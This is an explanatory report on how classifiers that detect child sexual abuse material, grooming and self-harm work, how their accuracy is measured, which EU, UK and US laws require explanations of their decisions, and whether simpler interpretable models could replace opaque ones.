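# Transparency and accuracy in AI classifiers that detect content harmful to children

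## How child-safety classifiers work and why they are hard to explain

A child-safety classifier is a machine-learning model that scores an image, message, conversation or account on how well it fits a harmful category such as sexual abuse, grooming, bullying or self-harm. Social media platforms, AI companies and schools use the scores to decide what to block, what to pass to a human reviewer and what to report to the authorities. Many of these models combine so many numbers that not even the engineers who built them can follow how they reach a score. This becomes a problem when a classifier flags someone and that person, or someone responsible for them, asks why.

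A teenager who loses an online game might write "I just wanna die" to a friend, and a classifier might flag the message as a possible sign of self-harm. *From "Fail Fast" to "Mature Safely"* (Ma, Alsoubai and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 33 online safety experts, quotes an industry professional who said the same phrase might mean that someone is thinking of suicide or might be "just the way some kids talk". The sender will want to know what was wrong with a joke, a parent will want to know whether the child is in danger, and a moderator will need to know whether the classifier flagged those four words alone or something earlier in the conversation. How much anyone can truthfully tell them depends on how the classifier works, what its owner will disclose, and who may lawfully see the data behind it.

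### Known material and new material

Hash matching, the older way of finding abuse images, looks for copies of known images and involves no prediction. Software turns an image into a short digital fingerprint, called a hash, and compares it with the hashes of child sexual abuse material (CSAM) that specialists have already verified. Small changes to an image barely change its perceptual hash, so a match usually survives resizing or compression, according to *Build with child safety in mind*, OpenAI's guide for software developers. A platform needs matching software, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA or Meta's PDQ, and a list of hashes. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which receives reports of online child abuse in the United States, supplies such lists. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British hotline, runs a matching service for small companies. When a file matches,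 the platform can simply explain that specialists have already examined this image, or one nearly identical to it, and confirmed that it is CSAM.

Hash matching cannot find a newly made image because the image is not yet on a list of known abuse material. *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), from ROOST, a group that builds free moderation software, attributes much of the new material to sextortion, sadistic online exploitation and generative AI. To find this material, a platform needs a classifier that estimates how likely an unfamiliar image is to be abusive. OpenAI has said it uses both methods on its own products, with hash matching for known images and a classifier from Thorn, a child-protection technology organisation, for new ones. It released its own classifier in November 2026.

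These image classifiers filter uploads, and *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) also lists their use in analysing reported material, prioritising cases and identifying victims. They also spare investigators some exposure to traumatic images. An unexplained score may be tolerable when it only moves a case up an investigator's queue, but it is harder to defend as grounds for closing somebody's account.

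### The main kinds of classifier

*Why AI 'Model Cards' Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* (François, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) compares the two ways companies build CSAM image classifiers. A direct classifier is trained on confirmed abuse images held by bodies such as NCMEC. A proxy system uses no such images in training and instead combines a model that detects nudity with one that estimates age, inferring from the two results that an image may be abusive. This avoids the legal difficulty of training on CSAM, but the system misses abuse that does not fit those two signals, such as images where no face is visible. A direct classifier can recognise a wider range of indicators.

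The proxy system's decisions are easier to explain because, unlike a direct classifier, it produces two intermediate results with plain meanings, one about nudity and one about age. A reviewer who thinks the age estimate is wrong can dispute that part alone, although the nudity and age models may each be opaque inside. François and colleagues report that an engineer choosing between products usually cannot find out which approach a vendor uses, let alone how well it works on AI-generated images or on video.

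Text classifiers are built to detect grooming, bullying and self-harm. In grooming, an adult gradually gains a child's trust in order to abuse the child later. Any single message may look harmless, so grooming models analyse patterns across a conversation. Ma and colleagues built a dashboard, MOSafely, that checks teenagers' single messages and whole conversations. Its classifiers for sexual content reached 87% accuracy on messages and 89% on conversations, while those for cyberbullying reached 82% on messages and only 68% on conversations. The models and tasks differ, so these figures are only loosely comparable, but they don't suggest that more context always makes classification easier. Another classifier in the dashboard predicts whether the other person is a stranger, a friend, a partner or a relative, because the same words carry different risks depending on who sends them.

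Self-harm detection is difficult because a model has to distinguish writing that discusses self-harm from writing that promotes it. François and colleagues warn that aggressive detection can put vulnerable young people under surveillance when they are looking for support. A model that is too cautious about flagging content, however, misses real crises.

General moderation models cover many harms at once. OpenAI's model for developers returns scores in 13 categories, including harassment, self-harm and, separately, expressed intent to self-harm. Its category for sexual content involving minors works only on text, and OpenAI tells developers never to send the model suspected CSAM. A platform that relies on a general model therefore still needs hash matching and a dedicated image classifier.

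### From a message to a decision

Most large platforms follow much the same steps to reach a decision about the teenager's message. Winder, Marsden and Rotundo (2023), in *Automated Content Classification (ACC) Systems*, interviewed platforms, software vendors and industry experts about these steps for Ofcom, the British communications regulator.

Software first turns the message into numbers. Engineers used to choose these numbers, or features, by hand: how many insults a message contains, say, or how old the account is. Larger platforms now rely heavily on embeddings. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a separate model has learned to produce, so that items with similar content tend to get similar lists. A classifier tuned to one policy, such as the policy on self-harm, then turns the list into a score. In a common design the last step is a weighted sum,

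z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ,

where the x's are the features, the w's are weights learned from labelled examples and b is a constant. The formula 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) then squeezes z into a score between 0 and 1.

A person can easily check that arithmetic, but whether it explains the score depends on what the x's are. For example, a small model might have three yes-or-no features and a constant, with these invented values: +3 if the message mentions wanting to die, −1.5 if it directly follows the end of a game, +2 if the sender has written about self-harm before, and a constant of −2. The teenager's message gets z = −0.5 and a score of 0.38. With earlier messages about self-harm, it would get z = 1.5 and a score of 0.82. A moderator could see exactly what raised the score and what lowered it. This is an interpretable model, one simple enough in form that a person can see how it reached a score.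 If several hundred unnamed embedding coordinates replaced the three features, the formula would be the same, but the moderator couldn't tell from it what about the message raised or lowered the score.

A commercial classifier may return little explanation of its result. Hive's *CSAM Detection*, the documentation for a product that the moderation company built with Thorn, describes a system that converts an image or video into an embedding, permanently deletes the original and classifies the embedding. In Hive's published sample response, CSAM has a score of 0.98, while pornography and "other" have 0.01 each. The response's field for reasons contains one word, the name of the category.

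A score leads to action only after someone chooses a threshold, the score above which the system flags an item. The threshold need not be 0.5. A developer who posted *Understanding category_scores moderation values* on OpenAI's forum was puzzled that the moderation model had flagged an image for violence at a score of 0.35. Developers receive the score and the flag but not the threshold. OpenAI advises them to treat scores as signals for their own policies, not as automatic decisions to block. It also warns that it keeps upgrading the underlying model, so developers may need to adjust their thresholds later. After an upgrade, the teenager's message could score differently even if its wording stayed the same.

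Most of the platforms and vendors that Winder and colleagues interviewed also keep a middle band for uncertain cases, which they send to human moderators. Large platforms consider this step necessary because people can work out intent from context. The moderators' decisions often become labels for the next round of training. For suspected CSAM, ROOST says review also needs trained reviewers, a record of each decision and a reliable channel for reports to NCMEC. The moderator is therefore the first person who needs an explanation, and usually starts with a category name and a number.

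### Measuring how often a classifier is right

Every performance measure in this field comes from four counts. In *KidsNanny*, Panchal, Talsaniya and colleagues (2026) tested their company's image filter for children on 1,054 pictures from the sexual category of UnsafeBench, a benchmark for image-safety classifiers. The filter has a visual stage, which analyzes the picture, and a text stage, which extracts any text in the picture and passes it to a language model that writes a verdict with an explanation. The counts below are for the visual stage alone and follow from the recall and the number of false alarms the company reports.

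| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe images | 608 | 75 | 683 |
| Safe images | 133 | 238 | 371 |
| Total | 741 | 313 | 1,054 |

- Precision is the share of flagged items that truly belong to the harmful category: 608 of 741, or 82%.
- Recall is the share of truly harmful items that the classifier flags: 608 of 683, or 89%.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the classifier wrongly flags: 133 of 371, or 36%.
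- Accuracy is the share of all items that the classifier gets right: 846 of 1,054, or 80%.
- The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), here 85%. It is high only when both are high.

Raising the threshold generally lowers both the false positive rate and recall, because the classifier flags fewer harmless and harmful items. No single figure shows which trade-off a company has chosen. On the same pictures, FalconsAI, a publicly available classifier, had the highest precision of the visual models, at 91%, but missed more than 59% of the unsafe images. Its maker could truthfully advertise the 91%. The low recall would show in the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and cannot be above 57% with those figures.

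The choice of test images matters as much. A false positive rate of 36% would make the filter unusable on family photographs, but when Panchal and colleagues also ran it on 11,685 pictures without people, it and its competitors wrongly flagged only about 1%. The safe images in the benchmark are presumably much more similar to the unsafe ones. Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of all items that are harmful. The base rate was 65% in the benchmark but is far lower on an ordinary platform, which lowers precision.

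Winder and colleagues found in 2023 that companies aimed for about 95% on balanced measures such as F1 but sometimes used models that scored in the 70s. They also describe how a company can easily inflate its results by widening the "unsure" band until every hard case goes to a human, then claiming a perfect moderation rate, although in practice the cost of moderators limits this.

Published figures can also be inconsistent. Ma and colleagues report an accuracy of 60% and an F1 score of 89% for their dashboard's image classifier, which is impossible on a yes-or-no task with one test set. If 40% of the answers are wrong, at most 60% can be correct flags. F1 equals twice the correct flags divided by the sum of twice the correct flags and the errors, so it cannot exceed 1.2 ÷ 1.6, or 75%. Perhaps the two numbers come from different test sets or from averages over several classes, or one is a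 misprint. The counts of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives would resolve the discrepancy.

### Three sources of opacity

Figures like these are part of transparency, which means openness about a whole system, including its purpose, data, error rates and use. An explanation is narrower and covers why one item received its score or why the platform acted on it. If a company published low error rates for its self-harm classifier, the teenager's parent would know how often such flags are wrong but not what triggered this one. Users also sometimes get a reason for a decision from a system whose error rate nobody outside the company knows.

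Some confusion comes from unclear labels, which can be fixed without changing the classifiers. One researcher whom Ma and colleagues interviewed saw a risk of "a hundred percent" next to the word "image" on the dashboard and could not tell what "image" referred to. Another asked for plain definitions of cyberbullying, spam and doxing.

The remaining difficulty in explaining these classifiers has three separate causes, one of which is complexity. Winder and colleagues write that moderation needs something close to a human grasp of content and context, and companies use large neural networks to get it. These models can carry biases that appear only in particular combinations of characteristics, which makes them hard to check for fairness as well as hard to explain. Engineers can use a separate method to estimate which parts of an input contributed most to the score, but the estimate may not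 accurately reflect how the model works.

Secrecy also makes these classifiers hard to explain, and would do so even if every model were simple. Platforms told Winder and colleagues that malicious actors quickly find ways around automated moderation, and many would not discuss the details of their live systems for that reason. Vendors also keep details from competitors. In *KidsNanny*, Panchal and colleagues withhold the exact models, their sizes and the sources of the training data as proprietary. Regulators should treat the two motives differently, because offenders could exploit a list of the phrases that trigger a grooming classifier, but it is hard to see how they would benefit from learning how many parameters an image model has.

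The law on possession is the remaining reason these classifiers are hard to explain. Possessing CSAM is a crime in most of the world, so an outside researcher cannot collect a test set and check a vendor's figures. Some developers cannot look at their own training data. Winder and colleagues describe vendors who work "blind", sending their training program to an organisation that can legally hold the material, such as a police force, which runs it and returns anonymised results. OpenAI trained and tested its 2026 classifier on material from past cases through what Rodriguez and colleagues describe as an access-controlled partnership with NCMEC. Nobody outside such an arrangement can look at a misclassified image and work out what went wrong.

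Using an interpretable model solves only the problem of complexity. Hash matching is about as simple as detection gets, yet a user who believes a match is mistaken cannot inspect the verified image behind it. A ten-line list of rules for detecting grooming would be easy for a moderator to read, but its owner would be reluctant to publish it because offenders could read it just as easily. Even if every weight in a weighted sum trained on CSAM were published, outsiders would still be unable to rerun the test that produced its error rate.

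The mix of causes varies by harm. All three apply to CSAM images. Messages about self-harm are private and sensitive, but possessing them is not a crime, so a platform can show the moderator the whole conversation and show the teenager the exact message it flagged. If its model is interpretable, the platform can also tell the moderator that the lost game lowered the score. It can then decide whether to tell the teenager or the parent too, because the technology no longer prevents it.

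## What the law requires to be explained, and to whom

If a platform deletes the teenager's "I just wanna die" message, European Union law entitles the teenager to a reason. If the platform only shows a helpline number, it probably does not have to give one. In the United States, platforms usually do not have to give a reason in either case. Where a duty to explain exists, users can mostly expect to learn which rule the platform applied and the facts behind its decision, while regulators can also ask how the classifier works.

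### Users whose content or account a platform restricts

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022 sets out the most detailed duty to explain. Under Article 17, a company that stores users' content must send the affected user a statement of reasons when it removes or demotes an item, or suspends an account, because the content is illegal or breaks its terms. The statement must give the facts behind the decision, the law or term the company relied on, why the content falls under it, and how to appeal. The company must also disclose whether it used automation in finding the content or making the decision. It does not have to reveal the classifier's score or how the classifier reached it.

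A platform does not have to give the user a statement of reasons when it carries out a removal order from a public authority, and the authority can choose when the user learns of the order. Article 17 has no similar exception for cases that a platform reports to the police on its own initiative. A platform that closes an account over suspected grooming must therefore give the user a reason, even if investigators would rather not alert the suspect. It could delay the statement by leaving the account open, but that might leave a child in danger.

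The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires deeper explanations but applies to fewer decisions. Article 22 restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Under Article 15, a person facing such a decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Permanently losing an account is probably significant enough to qualify, and being reported to the police almost certainly is, but losing one comment probably isn't.

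The leading case on what this information must contain is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), in which a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit score. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the company behind the score must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the customer's data. According to the press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result.

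In the invented self-harm example, the teenager's score was 0.38, but it would have been 0.82 if the teenager had written about self-harm before. Telling a user that earlier messages made this difference would give the kind of explanation the court described. An engineer can get the same comparison from an opaque model by running it twice, so the ruling does not require a model that a person can read. The explanation must still be accurate, so even a convincing one would fail the test if the model had relied on something else.

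A company cannot refuse to explain its classifier just by calling it a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which balances the interests of both sides, according to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025). The person seeking the explanation may therefore never see that information. The GDPR also allows national laws to limit access rights to protect criminal investigations.

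Platforms that send every flag to a moderator may fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR, because the machine no longer decides alone, but only if the moderator has real influence over the decision. In a 2023 ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU Court of Justice held that producing a score was itself an automated decision if lenders drew strongly on it. By similar reasoning, a classifier's flag may count as an automated decision if the moderator approves almost every flag within seconds.

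In July 2024, the Amsterdam District Court applied both laws to a child-safety error. Danny Mekić had posted about the EU's proposal to scan messages for CSAM. X's systems apparently mistook the post for abuse-related content, and X made Mekić's account harder to find. The court held that X had not given Mekić an adequate reason and had to provide meaningful information about the automated decision.

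The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds little for most of these classifiers. Its Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of significant decisions based on certain high-risk systems, but the high-risk list does not include content moderation. The list includes some police tools for assessing evidence or a person's risk of offending. In schools, it covers software that monitors tests for cheating, but not software that searches pupils' messages for signs of self-harm. It is less clear whether the list covers proxy systems for detecting CSAM, which estimate age from pictures of people. It includes biometric systems that sort people by protected characteristics, and a lawyer could argue that age is one of them. A team should check the current wording and start dates, because the Commission proposed amendments to the AI Act and the GDPR in November 2025. *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025)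 is the accompanying analysis.

The United Kingdom's Online Safety Act 2023 has no general equivalent of the EU's statement of reasons. Users can complain when a platform removes their content or suspends them, including when automated detection restricts content in a way the platform's terms do not allow. UK data protection law requires companies to tell people about significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement, and to let people contest them.

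### Children as readers

Most duties towards children concern how a company words its rules, and few add anything about explaining a particular decision. Article 14 of the DSA requires a service aimed mainly at minors, or used mainly by them, to explain its conditions and restrictions in a way they can understand. A general social network with millions of teenage users may not have this duty if most of its users are adults. Article 28 covers more services. It requires every online platform accessible to minors, except those run by the smallest companies, to protect minors' privacy, safety and security, but it does not require the platform to explain any particular flag.

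The GDPR requires clear and plain language, particularly in information addressed to a child. If a 14-year-old has the right to an explanation of an automated decision, the company must write one that a 14-year-old can follow. Under one of the regulation's recitals, which guide interpretation but are not binding, children should not be subject to significant decisions made by machines alone. European data protection authorities nevertheless accept in their guidance that such decisions may sometimes be necessary, for example to protect a child's welfare. This could permit a classifier to act immediately on a grooming attempt.

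Britain's children's code, which the Information Commissioner's Office enforces through data protection law, has more practical detail. It applies to online services that children are likely to use, and it sets out what to tell them in separate age bands, from children who cannot yet read to those aged 16 and 17. A company should give a short explanation when it starts to use a child's data. If a service lets parents monitor a child's activity, it should show the child an obvious sign while monitoring is on. These standards concern how the service uses data, so a company could meet them without explaining a classifier's score.

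In the United States, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act requires a service that collects personal data from children under 13 to tell their parents what it collects and let them review it. The Act does not require the service to explain what a classifier inferred from that data.

### What regulators can ask for

Under Article 40 of the DSA, the European Commission or the national regulator can require a very large platform (one with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU) to explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of its algorithms. A company that tells its users only that it used "automated means" must therefore be ready to tell a regulator much more. Officials have a duty of professional secrecy, which weakens the argument that an explanation would help competitors or offenders.

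In the UK, Ofcom can require companies to supply information and to demonstrate their algorithms in operation. Its illegal content codes, in force since March 2025, recommend hash matching for known CSAM on file-sharing services and large platforms where the risk is high enough. Under the codes, a platform that uses perceptual hashes should balance precision against recall, and human moderators should review a suitable proportion of the matches. The codes do not set a numerical error limit. In June 2025, Ofcom proposed also recommending automated detection of new CSAM and of content that encourages suicide, among other harms, where sufficiently accurate technology exists.

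The Online Safety Act bars Ofcom from using its codes to recommend automated analysis of private messages. Ofcom can instead order an individual company to use accredited technology to find CSAM, even in private messages. The technology must first meet minimum accuracy standards approved by a government minister. This power therefore depends on a classifier's accuracy, and a model could meet the standards even if its decisions cannot be explained.

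### What companies must tell the public

Article 15 of the DSA requires companies, except small ones, to publish a yearly report on their content moderation. For automated tools, the report must describe their purposes, give indicators of their accuracy and possible rate of error, and list any safeguards. Very large platforms must report twice a year and break down the accuracy indicators by official EU language. The breakdown could reveal that a grooming classifier performs well in English but badly in Maltese. However, the article does not define accuracy or require separate figures for each harm, so a company could hide a self-harm classifier's poor accuracy by combining its results with those of an excellent spam filter.

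Under the Online Safety Act, by contrast, a platform that uses automated detection to meet its duties on illegal content or on protecting children must state in its terms of service what kind of technology it uses, when it uses it and how it works. Of the duties to ordinary users in Europe, this comes closest to requiring an explanation of the model itself, although a general description is enough. Neither law requires a vendor to publish a model card for its classifier, so François and colleagues want developers to do so voluntarily.

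### The temporary EU law on scanning private messages

Several of the DSA's duties apply only to online platforms, a category that excludes private messaging. The EU's ePrivacy Directive forbids companies from scanning private messages unless users consent or the law makes an exception. A temporary exception dating from 2021 let webmail and messaging providers scan voluntarily for CSAM and grooming. It never covered bullying or self-harm, so a provider that wanted to check the teenager's private message for suicidal intent would have needed another legal basis.

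The first temporary law lapsed after 3 April 2026. According to the European Parliament's *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive*, the Commission had proposed a two-year extension, but Parliament wanted a shorter one that allowed detection of new material and grooming only after a concrete report. Talks with the Council, which represents the member states, failed. Parliament then rejected the proposal by 311 votes to 228, according to its *Child sexual abuse online* (2026). Agence Europe's *Four internet giants will continue to voluntarily detect child sexual abuse material* reports that Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snapchat announced on 4 April that they would keep scanning anyway. No EU-wide exception covered them until legislators adopted a successor, Regulation (EU) 2026/1881, in late July.

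The European Parliament and Council's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026) requires a provider that scans messages to tell its users clearly and prominently that it does this. The provider must explain "the logic behind the measures" and warn that it may share personal data with the police. If it blocks someone's account, it must explain how to seek redress, but the regulation does not require it to explain why it blocked the account. A person has to confirm any new material or grooming before the provider reports it to the authorities, but a match with known CSAM does not need that check.

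Providers must also publish yearly reports with the numbers and ratios of false positives for the different technologies they use. The first are due in early 2027. The old law contained the same duty, and the European Commission's *Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/1232* (2025) found that it worked badly. Five companies reported for 2023 and 2024. None used the standard form, which they said had arrived too late, and none gave separate error figures for each technology. They also measured errors differently.

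| Company | Error ratio for 2024 | What the company counted |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 0.54% (10 of 1,834) | Hash matches that human reviewers did not confirm |
| Meta | 0.12% (1,800 of 1.5 million) | Items restored after an appeal, as a share of all items acted on |
| Yubo | 13% | Cases flagged as grooming on which moderators took no action |
| LinkedIn | 0% (0 of 0) | Account actions reversed, as a share of appeals |
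| Microsoft | None | Too little data to calculate a ratio |

None of these figures is a false positive rate in the usual sense. Google and Yubo reported the share of flags that were wrong, so Yubo's 13% corresponds to a precision of 87%. Meta's ratio depends on users appealing, which they did for about 76,900 of the 1.5 million items, and any mistake that nobody appealed counted as a correct decision. The regulation contributes to this confusion because it requires "ratios of errors (false positives)" without stating what to divide by. The Commission has to draw up a new standard form and could specify the denominator there.

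The Commission's report also confuses precision with the false positive rate. It repeats a claim that Thorn's classifier can reach 99% precision, "meaning a 0.1% false positive rate". Both figures can be true only if at least about 9% of the scanned items are CSAM, but Microsoft identified CSAM in 0.00027% of the items it processed.

The Commission concluded that it had too little data to say definitively whether the scanning was proportionate, but added that there were no indications that it was disproportionate. In *Chat control evaluation report*, Patrick Breyer, a campaigner against the law, calls this a logical fallacy. The criticism is fair, because the companies had not told the Commission whether they used the least intrusive technology or had completed the required privacy assessments. Breyer argues less convincingly that, because the error ratios leave out human review, the technology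 must be even less accurate than they indicate. Leaving out human review makes the ratios a measure of the technology alone.

Negotiations on a permanent law, which the Commission proposed in 2022, were still open in early December 2026. Rudl (2026) reported in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* that Parliament insists providers may scan only specific users, with a judge's permission, while the Council and Commission disagree. At least nine governments want providers to be free to search for known material, new material and grooming, according to a digest of leaked documents, *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026).

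Encryption is also under negotiation again. The temporary law excludes end-to-end encrypted messages, and negotiators had provisionally agreed that the permanent one would too. However, the German Bar Association has warned that the Council's Irish presidency proposed dropping this explicit protection from the rules on voluntary scanning, as Reuter (2026) reported on 2 December in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*. The next negotiating session is due on 8 December. If it fails, the temporary law remains in force until 3 April 2028.

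### The United States

Federal law requires American companies to report apparent CSAM to NCMEC once they know about it. It does not require them to search for such material, tell the user about the report or explain what led to it. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act also protects companies that remove material in good faith because they consider it objectionable. Users wrongly flagged by a classifier must therefore usually rely on whatever appeal the company chooses to offer.

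Texas and Florida each passed a law in 2021 that requires explanations. The Texas law requires a large social media platform to tell users why it removed their content, unless it knows the content relates to an ongoing police investigation. Florida's law goes further than the DSA by requiring a thorough explanation of any algorithm that flagged the content. Industry groups argued that both laws violated the companies' freedom of speech. In July 2024 the Supreme Court sent the cases back to the lower courts without deciding whether the duties to explain were constitutional.

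California has a narrower rule for companion chatbots. Since January 2026, operators have had to publish their procedures for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. From July 2027, they must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. A parent could use these disclosures to learn what a company does after its system flags a conversation, but not why the system flagged a particular one.

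Schools have a stronger duty to explain. Under the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act of 1974, schools that receive federal education funding must let parents inspect their child's education records and respond to reasonable requests to explain them. These rights pass to the student at 18. If a school stores a self-harm flag in an education record, a parent can ask what it means. A school that buys an opaque classifier may be able to provide little more than the flagged message and the vendor's category name.

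### Whether the law forbids opaque models

None of these laws contains a general ban on opaque classifiers. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the court required companies to explain intelligibly how they used someone's data, and expressly said that disclosing a formula would not be enough. Under the DSA, a moderator can read a flagged conversation and write down the facts that justify closing the account, whatever the classifier relied on. An opaque model that only selects conversations for review is therefore much easier to defend than one that closes accounts by itself.

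The temporary scanning law comes closest to banning opaque classifiers. It limits grooming detection to "relevant key indicators and objectively identified risk factors", such as an age difference and the likely involvement of a child. A classifier that uses several hundred unnamed embedding coordinates is hard to reconcile with that wording, because its provider could not list the indicators. A provider could still feed named risk factors into a complex model, so the clause restricts a model's inputs more than how it combines them. The law also forbids text-scanning technology that can "deduce the substance of the content". Read strictly, this would rule out a language model that summarises a conversation to explain why it looks like grooming, even though moderators might find that kind of explanation the most useful.

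The main duties are as follows.

| Duty | Recipient | Minimum content |
|---|---|---|
| DSA, Article 17 | User whose content or account a company restricts | Facts, rule applied, any use of automation, routes of appeal |
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Person facing a significant decision by a machine alone | Procedure and principles actually applied to that person's data |
| DSA, Article 14 | Minors, on services aimed at them or used mostly by them | Conditions and restrictions in words they can understand |
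| UK children's code | Children likely to use a service | How it uses their data, in terms suited to their age |
| DSA, Article 40 | EU and national regulators of very large platforms | Design, logic, functioning and testing of algorithms, on request |
| DSA, Article 15 | The public | Purposes, accuracy indicators, possible error rate, safeguards |
| UK Online Safety Act | Users, through the terms of service | Kind of detection technology, when the platform uses it, how it works |
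| Regulation (EU) 2026/1881 | All users of a scanned messaging service | The fact of scanning, the logic behind it, possible sharing with police |
| Regulation (EU) 2026/1881 | User whose account a provider blocks | Routes to redress, but no reason |
| Regulation (EU) 2026/1881 | Regulators and the public | Yearly numbers and ratios of false positives |
| US law on reporting CSAM | User whom a company reports | Nothing |
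| US education records law | Parents, or students from 18 | Access to the record and a response to reasonable requests to explain it |

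## Testing how much accuracy a simpler model gives up

The law seldom rules out an opaque classifier, so the main argument for using one is its accuracy. If a short list of rules caught as many grooming conversations as a large neural network and raised no more false alarms, a company would struggle to justify the network.

In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman argued that the most accurate models are usually complex, and called the conflict between accuracy and simplicity the Occam dilemma. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict, and urges organisations to use interpretable models for decisions that seriously affect people's lives.

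Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial product that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about a person. On data from Broward County in Florida, a list of three rules about age, sex and past offences was about as accurate as COMPAS. Rudin also describes a 2018 credit-scoring competition whose organisers asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it. An interpretable model performed as well as the black boxes and won a prize.

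Sometimes a readable model leads to better accuracy. When Rudin's team predicted failures in New York City's power grid, different algorithms scored within 1% of one another on a fixed dataset. Because the engineers could understand the simpler models, they spotted errors in the data. Correcting those errors improved the predictions far more than changing the algorithm did.

Rudin proposes two rules for high-stakes decisions. The stricter one would ban a black box wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) considers a version in which the company must prove that no such model exists, and predicts that companies could then rarely, if ever, use black boxes for these decisions. The weaker rule would only require companies to report how accurate interpretable models are at the same task. This rule seems more practical for child safety, because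 a vendor can publish the accuracy of the best interpretable model it tried but can hardly prove that nobody will ever find an equally accurate one.

### Why an accurate simple model may exist

Rudin's theory builds on another of Breiman's observations, that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. Let F be a class of models, L(f) the error of a model f on a dataset, f* the model in F with the lowest error, and ε a small tolerance. The Rashomon set is then

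R(ε) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε }.

If the best model gets 10% of cases wrong and the tolerance is one percentage point, the set contains every model in the class that gets at most 11% wrong.

A large Rashomon set is likely to include some simple models. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) gives a geometric argument for this. Suppose every complex model has a simple one within a distance δ, where distance measures how much two models differ as functions. Each ball of radius δ that fits inside the Rashomon set must then contain a simple model, because its centre has a simple neighbour within δ. If four such balls fit without overlapping, there are at least four simple models that are nearly as accurate as the best complex one.

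*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) measures the size of the Rashomon set by its volume and gives conditions under which the set must contain simple models. Few teams could calculate that volume for a large neural network. Rudin suggests a more practical check, which is to see whether very different algorithms score about the same on a dataset. If they do, the dataset's Rashomon set is probably large.

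The argument has two main conditions. First, the outcome must be noisy, meaning the available data do not fully determine it. For example, someone's criminal record does not determine whether the police will arrest them again. Rudin (2025) explains in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that noise makes complex models generalise poorly. Analysts then have to restrict themselves to simpler classes of model, in which a larger share of the models perform about equally well. Second, simple models must be able to approximate the complex ones closely.

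Rudin accepts that complex neural networks dominate image recognition and language processing, and attributes this to a lack of noise, since a photograph of a chair always shows a chair. Rudin's experience of high-stakes decisions comes mainly from healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance, where the data often come as tables of meaningful features.

The argument that a simpler model gives up little accuracy is strongest when the features have plain meanings and the outcome is uncertain, as with a table listing how old each account is, how many strangers it contacts and how many of those strangers are children. The argument is weakest for raw images, because no weighted sum of pixel values comes close to a good image classifier.

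Free text falls in between. A few features can rarely capture everything a conversation means, which favours complex models. But the right label may also be uncertain, as with the teenager's "I just wanna die", so giving a simple model the earlier messages may help more than replacing it with a complex model that receives only those four words.

### What the simple options look like

The simplest text classifier is a weighted word list, which gives each word or phrase some points and adds them up. An algorithm can choose both the items and the points. Rudin describes one that allows only whole numbers from −10 to 10 and minimises the prediction error plus a penalty for every item it uses. The resulting scoring system for predicting re-arrest has five items. Four add a point and one subtracts a point, and a total of 3 means a risk of 88%. Anyone can check the sum by hand. But a word list ignores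 the context of a message, so "die" gets the same points in a threat, a joke and a song lyric.

A rule list is a series of if-then statements that a computer checks in order. CORELS, the algorithm behind the three-rule alternative to COMPAS, looks for the list that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules.

If λ is 0.01, an extra rule is worth adding only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. A hypothetical rule list for self-harm might first flag any message that mentions wanting to die if the sender has written about self-harm before, then clear any message sent right after a game, and finally flag any remaining message that mentions wanting to die. The second rule would clear the teenager's message, and a moderator could immediately see why.

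An additive model replaces each fixed weight in a weighted sum with a curve:

z = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ).

Each f converts one feature into a contribution, and a designer can draw f as a graph. This makes an additive model more flexible than a weighted sum, in which an age gap of 30 years must count ten times as much as a gap of three years. The contribution in an additive model can rise steeply at first and level off after ten years. Rudin argues that Breiman saw a conflict between accuracy and simplicity partly because the simple models of the time were mostly linear.

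The table below shows how an additive model for grooming might score one conversation. All the values are invented.

| Feature | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | | −4.5 |
| Age gap | 12 years | +2.5 |
| Time since first contact | 5 days | +1.0 |
| Requests to keep the chat secret | 1 | +2.0 |
| Total (z) | | 1.0 |

This total corresponds to a score of 0.73. Without the request for secrecy, z would be −1.0 and the score would be 0.27. A second request for secrecy might add only 0.5, because the first already provides most of the evidence.

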